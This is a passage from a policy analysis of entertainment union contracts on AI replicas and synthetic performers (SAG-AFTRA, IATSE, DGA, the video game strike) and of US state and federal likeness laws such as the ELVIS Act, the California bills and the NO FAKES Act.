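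Members ratified the contract with 91.42% in favor, but only 19.25% returned a ballot, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract had become less controversial since 2023, as the share of eligible members voting against it fell from about 8% to under 2%. The share voting for it also fell, from about 30% to about 18%.

The union won these terms without a strike, and AP (2026) reported that one never seemed likely. Instead, the union could offer the four-year contract that studios wanted for stability. It agreed to that length only after the studios had "made it worthwhile to members," according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The memory of the 2023 strike probably helped too. The union deserves credit for the value test, which restricts studios in a way they had no reason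 to want. But if studios had no immediate plans to use synthetics, the concession made little difference to them at the time.

### A fixed price in commercials

Advertisers had already agreed to a price for using synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA negotiates commercials contracts with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents the advertising industry. They reached a deal in April 2025 without a strike, unlike in the film and video game negotiations. The committee's chief negotiator was a partner at DLA Piper, which summarized the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025).

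A performer in a commercial earns a session fee for the work, then use fees when the advertiser runs the commercial and holding fees when it reserves the right to run it. If a commercial has at least one human principal performer on camera, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees for each synthetic performer. The producer also owes pension and health contributions on those fees and, where applicable, on the use and holding fees a human would have earned.

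The current scale rate includes raises of 5% in the contract's first year and 4% in its second. The example below uses the standard contribution rate of 23.5% and a round session fee of $1,000, which is not the actual rate. It ignores holding fees and any credit of session fees against use fees.

DLA Piper's summary leaves one point unclear, which is whether the producer owes the use fees themselves for a synthetic or only the contributions on them. The table gives both readings for a commercial that would earn a human $5,000 in use fees:

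| | Session fees | Use fees | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performer | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,410 | $7,410 |
| Synthetic, use fees owed | $1,500 | $5,000 | $1,527.50 | $8,027.50 |
| Synthetic, contributions only | $1,500 | $0 | $1,527.50 | $3,027.50 |

If the producer owes use fees, a synthetic performer costs about 8% more than a human. If the producer owes only the contributions, the synthetic performer costs less than half as much as a human. Charging 1.5 session fees would then deter only advertisers whose commercials earn performers little in use fees. At this session fee, the synthetic performer becomes cheaper once a human's use fees would exceed $617.50.

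The rule also has a gap when every performer in a commercial is synthetic. No fixed price applies, and the producer and the union negotiate whether the producer should contribute to the benefit plans and how much. An advertiser might therefore pay less by using no human performers at all.

For a digital replica, the producer pays 1.5 session fees for each commercial, plus the same use and holding fees as for a live performance.

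### Whether a price or an arbitration deters more

Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty "is itself a deterrent," because a studio takes a risk whenever an arbitrator might disagree with it about a synthetic performer's value. Whether that risk deters a studio more than a fixed price depends on how likely the studio is to lose and how much it would then pay.

If a film role would pay a human $10,000, using a synthetic performer instead would cost the studio $10,000 every time under the Tilly tax. Under the 2026 contract, if an arbitrator would award $30,000 when the union won, the studio's expected cost would exceed the tax only if the union had more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If the award were $15,000, the union would need more than a two-in-three chance. Nobody can reliably estimate the award or the union's chance of winning until arbitrators have decided some cases.

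For small roles, the procedure may matter more than the damages. A month of notice and bargaining could easily cost more than a day's wages for an actor, so few producers would go through it to save that amount. For a leading role, the saving is much larger and could justify the effort. A price based on minimum session fees would hardly deter a studio, because it would be tiny next to a star's salary. A payment equal to the star's own fee, or damages on that scale, would be a much stronger deterrent.

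A fixed price is easier to enforce than a test of "significant additional value". The producer of a commercial must pay within 30 days of the first broadcast, and the union does not have to prove anything about artistic value. Arbitration over the test takes time and money, and the union could lose. An early ruling that lower costs count as "significant additional value" would weaken the test for every later production, while a large award against a studio would strengthen it.

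The 2026 rule is probably the stronger deterrent for now, because a major studio has little to gain from becoming the first test case. The deterrent could weaken as synthetic performers improve and save studios more money. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that negotiating over real projects would help prepare for firmer rules in the next contract. The current contract runs until June 30, 2030, so the union may have to rely on the undefined phrase for four years.

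## How the contract terms spread and how far they are enforced

Other entertainment unions negotiated AI terms soon after the 2023 film and television settlements. Voice actors got terms similar to those of film actors, and sometimes stricter. Crew members and animators, whose work doesn't depend on a recognizable voice or face, got much weaker terms.

### Voice actors in television animation

SAG-AFTRA also represents voice actors in television animation and negotiates for them with the same studios. Their 2023 contracts incorporated the film and television terms except where the two sides agreed on changes, according to a summary from SAG-AFTRA (2024). SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025) describes several changes, which adapt rules written for faces to performers whom the audience only hears:

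- A studio needs consent to put a performer's name into an AI prompt, even without the facial feature that the film rule requires.
- A studio must notify the union and bargain over any synthetic voice, even if the character is not human.
- Residuals for a replica reflect what the actor earned for its use, as well as the time the actor would have spent performing.

The union still cannot veto a synthetic voice. SAG-AFTRA reported that members approved the contracts with 95.52% in favor. The contracts had a three-year term ending on June 30, 2026.

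### The video game strike

Video game companies bargain separately from the Hollywood studios. SAG-AFTRA members went on strike against them on July 26, 2024. Network ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* gives the strike's length as 320 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports that AI was the only unresolved issue by December 2024. This makes the dispute a clearer test of union power over AI than the 2023 strikes, which were also about pay and streaming.

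A SAG-AFTRA chart comparing both sides' proposals shows how far apart they were. By the union's account, the companies wanted to protect a performer only where one actor matched one character. Games often blend several people's voices, and almost always their movements, so this would have excluded many performers. The companies also wanted to use recordings from public sources such as YouTube without applying the contract, and did not consider the work of movement performers to be "performance." The union published the chart during the dispute, so it may not be entirely fair to the companies.

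The two sides reached a tentative deal on June 9, 2025, according to The Beat's *New SAG-AFTRA union deal starts to set AI restrictions* (2025), and the union suspended the strike two days later. Members ratified the contract in July with 95.04% of the vote, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Minimum pay immediately rose by 15.17%.

The companies gave up much of their position on public recordings. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that in most cases they must now get consent and bargain before making a replica from nonunion material or by prompting an AI system with a performer's name. Protection for movement performers is less clear. The contract covers digital versions of a performer's physical likeness in new scripted scenes, but it exempts traditional animation software and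 character rigging, which gives a digital character a movable skeleton. An actor whose movements are used to animate a monster may therefore have little claim to a replica payment.

The game contract adapts the film model in several ways:

| | Film and television, 2023 | Video games, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a replica made from union work | The daily rate for each day the performer would have worked | For voices, a minimum rate for each generated line of about ten words |
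| Pay for a replica made from other material | Negotiated individually | Negotiated individually, unless the game generates speech live |
| Use during a strike | Allowed if the performer had already consented | Performers can suspend consent, except for live speech already built into a game |

Payment by the line suits games because a replica can produce in minutes what would take an actor days to record. A performer whose replica speaks 3,000 words would earn the minimum for about 300 lines. This method does not work when a game generates speech during play, since nobody knows in advance how much the character will say. JikGuard's *SAG-AFTRA proposed AI protections* puts the minimum for this use at 7.5 times the ordinary rate. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, notes that speech generated during play has a minimum rate whatever material the replica was made from.

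Performers must also know more about the job before they consent. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* lists what they must know: the game's genre, the size of the role, and whether the content is sexual or violent or includes slurs. As in film, employers usually cannot get consent for future games when they first hire a performer.

There is a strong case that the union caused these terms, because the companies held out for months over AI alone, then accepted limits they had resisted. Some of the ideas may also have spread back to Hollywood, since the 2026 film and television contract restricts the use of replicas during a strike, as the game contract did a year earlier.

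### Crews and animators

The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents film and television crews, from camera operators to costume designers. It agreed on AI terms with the AMPTP in 2024 without a strike. Bleeding Cool reported that 85.9% of voters approved the main Hollywood agreement.

Article L of IATSE's *2024 IA Basic Agreement* (2026) lets a studio require crew members to use "any AI System," including for creative work, whereas the writers' rule bars studios from making writers use AI to generate script material. A crew member may ask for a consultation if the production schedule leaves time for one.

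The article does bar employers from requiring workers to provide their prompts in a way that displaces a covered employee, a restriction that the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024) included in its summary. This protection is narrower than it may seem. If a costume department started using an image generator for sketches and then needed two illustrators instead of four, the union could use this clause only by showing that the jobs disappeared because the employer made someone provide prompts. Showing that the software made the work faster would not be enough.

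Crews gained some protections that the writers' AI article lacks. If someone sues over AI output that an employee produced on the job, the employer must cover the employee's legal defense and liability, unless the employee was grossly negligent or broke the company's disclosed AI policies. Each company must also meet the union every quarter, on request, to identify significant new AI tools. The agreement describes training as the "preferred method" of dealing with the effects of new technology and sets up a committee to organize the training.

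A side letter to the agreement requires employers to bargain over the effects of AI on workers, where the law requires it and the union asks. It also extends older "Technological Change" clauses to crafts that did not have one. The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2025), a contract with Sony Pictures Animation, shows how such a clause works. Its text refers to a 1965 agreement among Hollywood unions, and it defines technological change as new "devices or equipment." Sony has an "unrestricted right" to make these changes, and the union cannot challenge the decision in arbitration. The union can only dispute what Sony owes the people affected:

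- Sony must try to retrain a displaced worker who qualifies for another available job.
- If it offers no suitable job or training, it owes displacement pay of one week for one or two years of service, three weeks for five to nine years, and five weeks for ten or eleven.
- A year counts only if the person worked at least 200 days for Sony, so artists who move between studios may qualify for little or nothing.

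The Animation Guild, the IATSE local that represents more than 6,000 animation workers, won notice and consultation on AI in its 2024 talks with the AMPTP. Members cannot refuse to use the technology or stop studios from training AI on their work, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. Three members of the negotiating committee publicly opposed the deal, though the guild's executive board said 90% of the committee supported it. TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers* reported that the contract passed with 76.1% of the vote. Cartoon Brew contrasted this with the 99% who approved the writers' contract in 2023.

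Wage increases spread between these contracts much more easily than AI terms. The animators, the animation voice actors and Sony's animation staff all got raises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years, but only the voice actors got the right to refuse a replica. The crews, the animators and the animation voice actors all reached their contracts without striking over them, so whether a group struck can't fully explain the difference. The voice actors benefited from the film actors' strike, and studios also needed permission to copy their voices. An animation studio usually owns its employees' drawings, so it can reuse or train on them without asking.

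### The directors' contract

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) settled its first AI terms in June 2023, while the writers were on strike. According to the DGA's summary (2023), employers had to assign directors' duties to a person and could not use generative AI for creative elements without consulting the director or other covered employees. TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported that some members objected to the phrase "without consultation." They had reason to worry, because an employer can consult a director and then ignore the director's advice.

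The 2026 contract keeps these terms and adds that a director has the same creative rights over a scene whether a camera or a computer produces it. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up this principle as "footage is footage." Without this rule, a studio could have tried to take scenes away from a director by generating them. The rule does not limit how much footage the studio generates, and it costs the studio little because someone has to supervise the work anyway.

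Directors also get notice when a studio licenses their work to train generative AI, and an employer-funded program to improve their AI skills, the Miami Herald reported. Writers and actors received a similar notice provision in 2026. The two sides reached the deal on June 9, 2026, according to the DGA (2026), and members ratified it later that month.

### How a union enforces an AI clause

Enforcement starts when someone notices a breach. An actor may recognize their own voice in a scene they never recorded, but in most cases the union depends on information from the employer. The video game contract requires the employer to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a digital replica and how it calculated the performers' pay. The union can then compare the report with the game.

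If the employer does not fix the problem, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer broke the contract. If the two sides cannot settle it, they take it to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds them both. The early stages alone can take months. Under Sony's animation contract, either side has 30 days to request a new pay rate for a job that technology has changed. The two sides then have 30 days to agree and another 30 to start the later stages of the grievance procedure, so up to 90 days can pass before those stages begin.

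Arbitrators also have limited powers. Under the IATSE agreement, the arbitrator can award any remedy except an injunction, and cannot prohibit or restrict an AI system or its output. The film actors' contract has a similar limit. A studio that breaks the rules may have to pay, but it can keep using what it made. If the worker would have earned little, the union could easily spend more on the case than it recovers.

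A union can also file an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB if an employer changes working conditions without bargaining. This is not necessarily faster, because the board may put a charge on hold while the two sides use the grievance procedure in their contract. In NLRB's *Apple Studios Louisiana LLC* (2022), a case unrelated to AI, the board received the charge in June 2022, deferred it the next month and dismissed it in September 2025, more than three years later. One case does not establish a typical duration, but a production could easily finish and reach audiences in that time.

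### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025, the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader character that talked with players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who died in 2024, had agreed to let the company Respeecher use his archived recordings in this way, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

On May 19, during the video game strike, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of *Fortnite*'s owner, Epic Games. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) accuses Llama of using AI voices to replace union work without giving notice or bargaining. The law firm Proskauer pointed out in *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) that the union was challenging the process, not the technology.

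The case shows a limit of individual consent. SAG-AFTRA's statement supported the right of performers and their estates to license their voices. Its complaint concerned other actors, who had previously imitated Vader's voice in games and no longer had that work. Jones's consent could not protect them, so they had to rely on the employer's duty to bargain with their union.

The outcome of the charge is unclear, but the charge did not stop Epic from developing the technology. In April 2026, the company introduced Conversations, an experimental feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk with players. Many of these creators have probably not signed any SAG-AFTRA contract. Even if the union can bargain with Epic's subsidiary over Darth Vader, it may have no one to bargain with over the characters these creators add.

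### Arbitration rulings so far

There appears to be no public arbitration ruling on the AI terms for writers, actors or crews as of late 2026. Arbitration is often private, so there may be decisions that neither side has announced.

Journalists do have a ruling, against the news organization Politico. An arbitrator found that it broke its union contract by launching two AI products without the required notice, bargaining and human oversight, Talking Biz News reported. One produced live summaries of political events in 2024, including the Democratic National Convention, and the other wrote reports for paying subscribers. The decision shows that a union can win an AI case when a contract sets clear duties and the product is public. A breach would be harder to prove inside a film production, where AI may contribute to an early draft or a background image that nobody outside the company sees.

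A 2025 arbitration, though it did not involve AI, is a reason to doubt SAG-AFTRA's confidence that arbitrators will read vague consent terms in performers' favor. The union argued that a studio reusing film clips in a sequel needed to negotiate separately with the highly paid performers in those clips. It lost, according to MSK (2025), the law firm that represented the studio.

### Use that escapes the contracts

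Undisclosed AI use is the hardest breach to detect. If a producer gives a writer an AI draft disguised as the producer's own notes, the writer may never learn that the full fee was due. Workers can also hide AI use from employers, for example to meet a deadline without asking permission.

*Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) includes an appendix on this "shadow AI" in the creative industries. The book grew out of a weekly newsletter, and Woodbridge runs a studio that uses the tools. His experience is useful, but it does not measure how often people break union contracts. The book also cites an Adobe survey in which 86% of 16,000 creators in eight countries said they used generative AI. That survey does not measure breaches either, because it covered creators in general, not union productions, and Adobe sells such tools. Even an accurate figure for use would not show how many people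 had hidden it or had to disclose it.

Some uses escape enforcement because people disagree about what the rules cover. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) reports that in July 2026, lawyers and advertising professionals were still trying to work out when an edited performance counts as a digital replica rather than ordinary digital editing. They were also unsure how the commercials contract applies across borders. Even an advertiser that wants to comply could therefore find it hard to know which uses require payment when it makes a commercial in several countries.

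Outside suppliers create a similar problem. A union contract binds the companies that sign it, but much visual-effects and localization work goes to specialist firms, some of them abroad. A studio may still be responsible for what a supplier does with an actor's replica, but the union has to find out about it before it can enforce the contract. If the supplier's workers have no union, there may be nobody on the project with a reason to report the use of AI.

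The IATSE side letter's exception for experiments is another gap. A producer can test AI on a real production without triggering the rules on technological change if the test is temporary, uses union workers, and is mainly meant to find out whether the system works. The side letter sets no fixed time limit, so a producer could prolong a trial by continuing to call it a test.

Other workers know about the AI but have little choice. Actors can refuse a later use of their replica without losing the original job, but crew members have no equivalent protection. A designer who refuses an employer's instruction to use an image generator may lose the job, and the contract supports the employer.

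### Effects on employment

The best-known number in the animation dispute is a forecast that AI could eliminate 62,000 entertainment jobs by 2027, including jobs in 3D modeling and character design. The Los Angeles Times reported the estimate, which comes from a study released in 2024. The Animation Guild and three other artists' groups commissioned the study while the guild was preparing to bargain over AI. The forecast is not evidence of jobs already lost.

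Hui, Reshef and Zhou measured changes in freelancers' work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. According to Marciniak's (2026) summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, freelancers in the most exposed occupations lost both work and earnings. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the most successful may have lost more than others. This is good evidence that AI can reduce demand for creative work, but it does not measure the effect in unionized film and television, where contracts set minimum pay and productions hire whole crews.

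In Hollywood, AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from that of the general fall in production. Studios were already making fewer shows, and the DGA's president, Christopher Nolan, cited the industry's contraction as a reason to accept a four-year contract. An animator who loses a job may have lost it to AI, to a canceled series or to a studio's decision to move work abroad, and total employment figures cannot show which.

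A better test would compare crafts within the same productions. AI can already do much of a concept artist's work but little of the work of a grip, who sets up camera and lighting equipment. If production falls and both lose work at the same rate, AI is probably not the main cause. If concept artists lose work much faster, AI is a more likely cause, though researchers would still have to rule out outsourcing. The unions may learn some of this directly, because AI's effect on jobs is a listed topic for IATSE's meetings with individual companies. But the representatives who attend must sign confidentiality agreements, so little of what they learn is likely to become public.

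## Laws on voice and likeness

Union contracts do not bind someone who clones a singer's voice at home or the company that sells the software, so artists' organizations also asked legislatures for rules that would apply to everyone.

### Gaps in the older right of publicity

States developed the right of publicity mainly to stop advertisers from profiting from famous people's identities without paying them. It is poorly suited to AI replicas.

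Many older laws cover only advertising and merchandise. California's main statute protecting living people is one of them, so it offers little help against a song or film that features a replica but isn't used to sell another product.

Voice imitations are also hard to challenge in court. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial. A federal appeals court held that the California statute covered only her actual voice. She could still sue under judge-made law, but the court limited that claim to deliberate imitation of a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A little-known voice actor whose clone narrates an audiobook would struggle to meet that test.

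The right of publicity also ends at death in some states and continues for decades in others. A performer may have no one they can practically sue, because the uploader is often anonymous and Section 230, a federal law, shields online platforms from most claims over what users post. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether that exception includes state right of publicity laws.

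### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's 1984 publicity law, passed after disputes over Elvis Presley's estate, protected a person's name, photograph and likeness, mostly against use by advertisers. The ELVIS Act, in force since July 1, 2024, added voice to these protections and made three larger changes.

First, the law covers simulated voices as well as real ones, which closes the gap that Midler encountered. Second, it forbids making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person did not authorize it, whether or not the use advertises anything. Third, it allows suits against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. That would clearly include an app sold as a clone of one country singer, but probably not a general-purpose speech generator.

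The act protects everyone, not only celebrities. The right lasts for ten years after death and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially. A court can order the violator to stop, pay damages and hand over the profits. The act exempts news, commentary, satire, parody and some portrayals of real people, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

A record label can also sue if it has an exclusive contract with the artist. This helps a musician who can't afford a lawsuit, but it also lets the label sue to protect its own interests. The major labels backed the bill alongside musicians, and it passed both chambers unanimously.

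### California's two laws

AB 2602 applies to contract clauses that let a company use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that covers replicas. A vague clause can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it and the performer signed or initialed clearly stated terms.

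The law applies to new replica performances from January 1, 2025, even under older contracts. A company that relies on a void clause lacks permission to use the replica, but the law sets no damages, so the performer must sue under another law.

The phrase "reasonably specific description" is the same one that SAG-AFTRA and the studios had put in their contract ten months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. It appears again in the federal NO FAKES Act:

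| | Actors' contract, 2023 | California's AB 2602 | NO FAKES Act, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Performers working under the contract | Anyone who provides personal or professional services | Everyone |
| "Reasonably specific description" of uses | Required for consent | Required unless a qualifying lawyer or union represented the person | Required unless a union contract covers replicas |
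| Time limit | None; consent continues after death unless the performer limited it | None | Ten years for a living adult |
| Effect of a vague description | The union can seek money in arbitration | The company cannot enforce the clause | The license is invalid |

The shared wording is good evidence that a term the union won in bargaining shaped the law. The law mattered most to performers outside the union, since SAG-AFTRA's members already had the protection. For the same reason, it changed little for the big studios.

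AB 1836 restricts the use of digital replicas of dead celebrities. California's earlier law gave heirs control over a dead celebrity's voice and image in advertising and merchandise but largely exempted films, television and music, so a studio could have cast a replica of a dead actor without asking the family. Under AB 1836, anyone who makes or distributes such a replica in an audiovisual work or sound recording without consent owes the heirs $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The right lasts 70 years and applies only to people whose identity had commercial value when they died. News, satire, parody and documentary or biographical portrayals are exempt, unless a biographical portrayal creates the false impression that it is an authentic recording.

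For a major film, $10,000 is a trivial sum, so the main financial risk is liability for actual losses, which could include the fee a star's estate would have charged.

### New York's laws

New York has had a law on replicas of dead performers since 2021. Its protection lasts for 40 years after death. The original version let a company avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer that the replica was unauthorized. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill to strengthen the requirement for heirs' consent. New York also adopted a contract rule that closely follows AB 2602.

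New York's most unusual law, which Hochul signed on the same occasion, requires anyone who produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know is in it. The requirement applies from June 2026, and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Audio advertisements are exempt, as are advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work.

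The law's definition of a synthetic performer closely resembles the one in the 2023 actors' contract, but the law requires only disclosure, not consent or payment. It can make advertisers hesitate to use synthetic performers only if they expect the public to dislike the practice.

### From the Copyright Office's report to the NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 report on digital replicas described state law as a patchwork and set out what a federal law should contain. The Office wanted the law to protect everyone, famous or not, and to cover noncommercial uses as well as advertising. Under its proposal, people would be liable for distributing a replica but not for merely creating one. The Office favored licenses of five to ten years and opposed letting people sell the rights to their likeness outright during their lifetime, since a young performer might otherwise give them up permanently.

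The NO FAKES Act follows most of this advice. The version of May 20, 2026 was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, after a 2023 draft and introductions in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended it, and the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains the amended text.

The bill would give every person the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica must be new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as that person. The bill therefore does not cover human impressionists or crude cartoons. It also excludes authorized sampling, remixing and remastering of recordings, which suits the record labels.

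A living person can license the right but cannot transfer it, even in bankruptcy. A child's license lasts at most five years, ends when the child turns 18 and needs a court's approval. None of these limits apply where a union contract covers replicas, so studios could keep following the rules they negotiated with SAG-AFTRA.

The ten-year limit on adult licenses is weaker than it looks because a company can keep using an authorized replica already in a film or song after the license expires, as long as it follows the license's terms. A label could therefore record an artist's replica in the ninth year and sell the recording indefinitely. The bill improves the terms of consent but doesn't stop a label from making a replica license a condition of a record deal, so it gives new artists no more power to refuse.

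When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they show that they have actively used the person's voice or likeness in public. The committee made this much easier by counting the commercial availability of an old film or recording as active use, so the estate of almost any artist whose work remains on sale could keep renewing. The Copyright Office had been more cautious, suggesting perhaps 20 years with a possible extension.

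### Liability and removal

The bill creates liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public. It also covers products and services designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without permission. This second provision does not apply to general-purpose AI systems, even if a user makes an unlawful replica with one. The bill does not regulate how AI systems are trained.

Most defendants are liable only if they knew that a replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. A platform that hosts users' material normally has to act only after it receives a notice. It must then remove the replica as soon as is technically and practically feasible. Video-sharing sites and similar platforms must also block later uploads that match the removed file's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies exact or nearly exact copies. A platform that follows this procedure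 is not liable.

A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages plus the violator's profits, or these amounts if they are higher:

| Violator | Amount for each work that contains the replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

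A platform that ignored the rules would owe $5,000 per display and would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 displays of one clip. The bill also defines itself as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not claim immunity under that section.

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) notes that the bill draws on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, including its provision allowing record labels to sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract.

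The bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025. This exception would preserve the ELVIS Act and California's two laws, which took effect on January 1, but New York's later changes covering dead performers might not survive. The bill would also leave in place state laws on sexual and election-related replicas.

### Who supported the bill, and what they stood to gain

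The list of endorsers is unusually broad. It includes SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the three major record companies, the studios' trade association, the talent agencies CAA and WME, and the technology companies OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office. Their statements all praise protection for individuals, so the bill's text is a better guide to what each endorser gains.

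The NO FAKES Act would give labels the right to sue. Labels also want fewer and simpler cases, and their trade association, the RIAA, predicts in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) that "one national rule" will reduce litigation. That prediction overstates the effect, since the older state laws would survive.

The bill would let filmmakers use a replica to portray a real person in a biographical film without permission, even with "some degree of fictionalization," if viewers would not mistake the result for an authentic recording. Disney endorsed the bill and praised its safeguards for "legitimate storytelling."

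Talent agencies earn commission on their clients' deals, and a client with an enforceable right has more to license. CAA's chief executive, Bryan Lourd, was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act in a *New York Times* essay on November 21, 2026 (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

The bill limits the liability of AI developers and platforms in fairly predictable ways. It mostly protects general-purpose systems like those OpenAI sells, and YouTube can avoid damages by removing material on request. Endorsing a ban on unauthorized replicas costs an AI developer far less than accepting a duty to license its training data. The head of the National Music Publishers' Association, which supports the bill, said that "more needs to be done, including protections against unlicensed training."

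Spotify and the streaming services' trade association welcomed the changes but said issues remained. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objected that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material and would not create a uniform national standard.

### The free-speech dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill as drafted. The group argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress.

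The sponsors can point to the bill's exceptions for news, documentary and biographical portrayals, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and "fleeting or negligible" uses, though none of these protect sexually explicit replicas. The 2026 version also added a way for people to contest a removal. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a replica as unlawful owes at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation.

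Despite these safeguards, the procedure favors the person who complains. Someone who wants a video removed can sign the notice electronically, but the person who posted it must sign a response by hand before a notary, supply an address, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and may choose not to restore it.

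Platforms also have an incentive to remove lawful satire. The bill gives satirists no claim against a platform for removing it, but a platform that leaves satire up may owe damages if a court later decides that the exception doesn't apply. The bill reduces a platform's liability if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That wording doesn't clearly help a platform that knew the material was a replica but reasonably thought it was satire.

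Objectors also have reason to worry about anonymity, because a complainant can get a subpoena from a court clerk for an uploader's identity without first persuading a judge that the video is unlawful.

On June 16, SAG-AFTRA's open letter supporting the bill had more than 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The committee approved the bill two days later. The letter showed senators that the bill had support, but it probably did not lead to the vote, because the bill already had 16 sponsors and was already on the committee's agenda.

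The committee acted by voice vote, which made its members look more united than they were. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about speech. Padilla thought the new version was substantially better but wanted the duties of game developers, streaming services and smaller platforms tailored more closely to them.

On September 30, the Republican sponsor Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected and, as Raw Story reported, asked whether the bill might apply to satire from *The Onion* or the AI images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would already be illegal offline. Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related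 bill there is" and cited its hearings and revisions.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. Scams can be stopped without a procedure that makes satire slow to restore, and a bill can go through many hearings without fixing that problem. But Cruz's examples are weaker than they sound, because the bill expressly exempts satire and he did not base his objection on any particular gap in that exemption. The bill had not become law when Lourd published his essay in November.

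### A satirical film about a senator

Suppose a filmmaker, without a sitting senator's consent, releases a comedy in which a realistic replica of the senator sells military secrets.

Under the NO FAKES Act, the filmmaker would probably win in court. The film mocks a public official, and the exception for satire can apply even if the joke is not obvious. However, the satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest," terms the bill does not define, and the senator's lawyers could argue that the film is mainly a smear, despite its jokes. A trailer would also be exempt if the replica were relevant to the film. Tennessee's law should lead to a similar result, because it also exempts satire that the First Amendment protects. AB 1836 would not apply because the senator is alive.

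Suppose a fan posts the sale scene by itself ten days before an election, and viewers who haven't seen the film think it is real. The satire defense is weaker without the rest of the film, though still arguable. The senator's office sends a notice, and the platform removes the clip and blocks identical copies. Even if the fan finds a notary the same afternoon, the waiting period runs past election day.

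If the senator's office never considered whether the clip was satire, the fan could seek $25,000, but only by suing after the election. If the office honestly but wrongly decided that the clip wasn't satire, the fan could recover nothing for the false notice. The bill therefore protects the film much better than it protects a timely excerpt. A faster process for political speech, or a duty to restore material that clearly falls within an exception, would narrow this gap without weakening a singer's claim against a fake song.

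### Denmark's proposal

In June 2025 the Danish government proposed using copyright law to protect people against realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice. The protection would cover ordinary people as well as artists, last for 50 years after death and exempt satire and parody. The proposal would also separately protect performers against imitations of their performances. The Danish approach differs from American law in placing this protection beside copyright. Like the NO FAKES Act, the proposal would mainly help people get imitations removed and would not regulate AI training.

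### Whether artists won these laws

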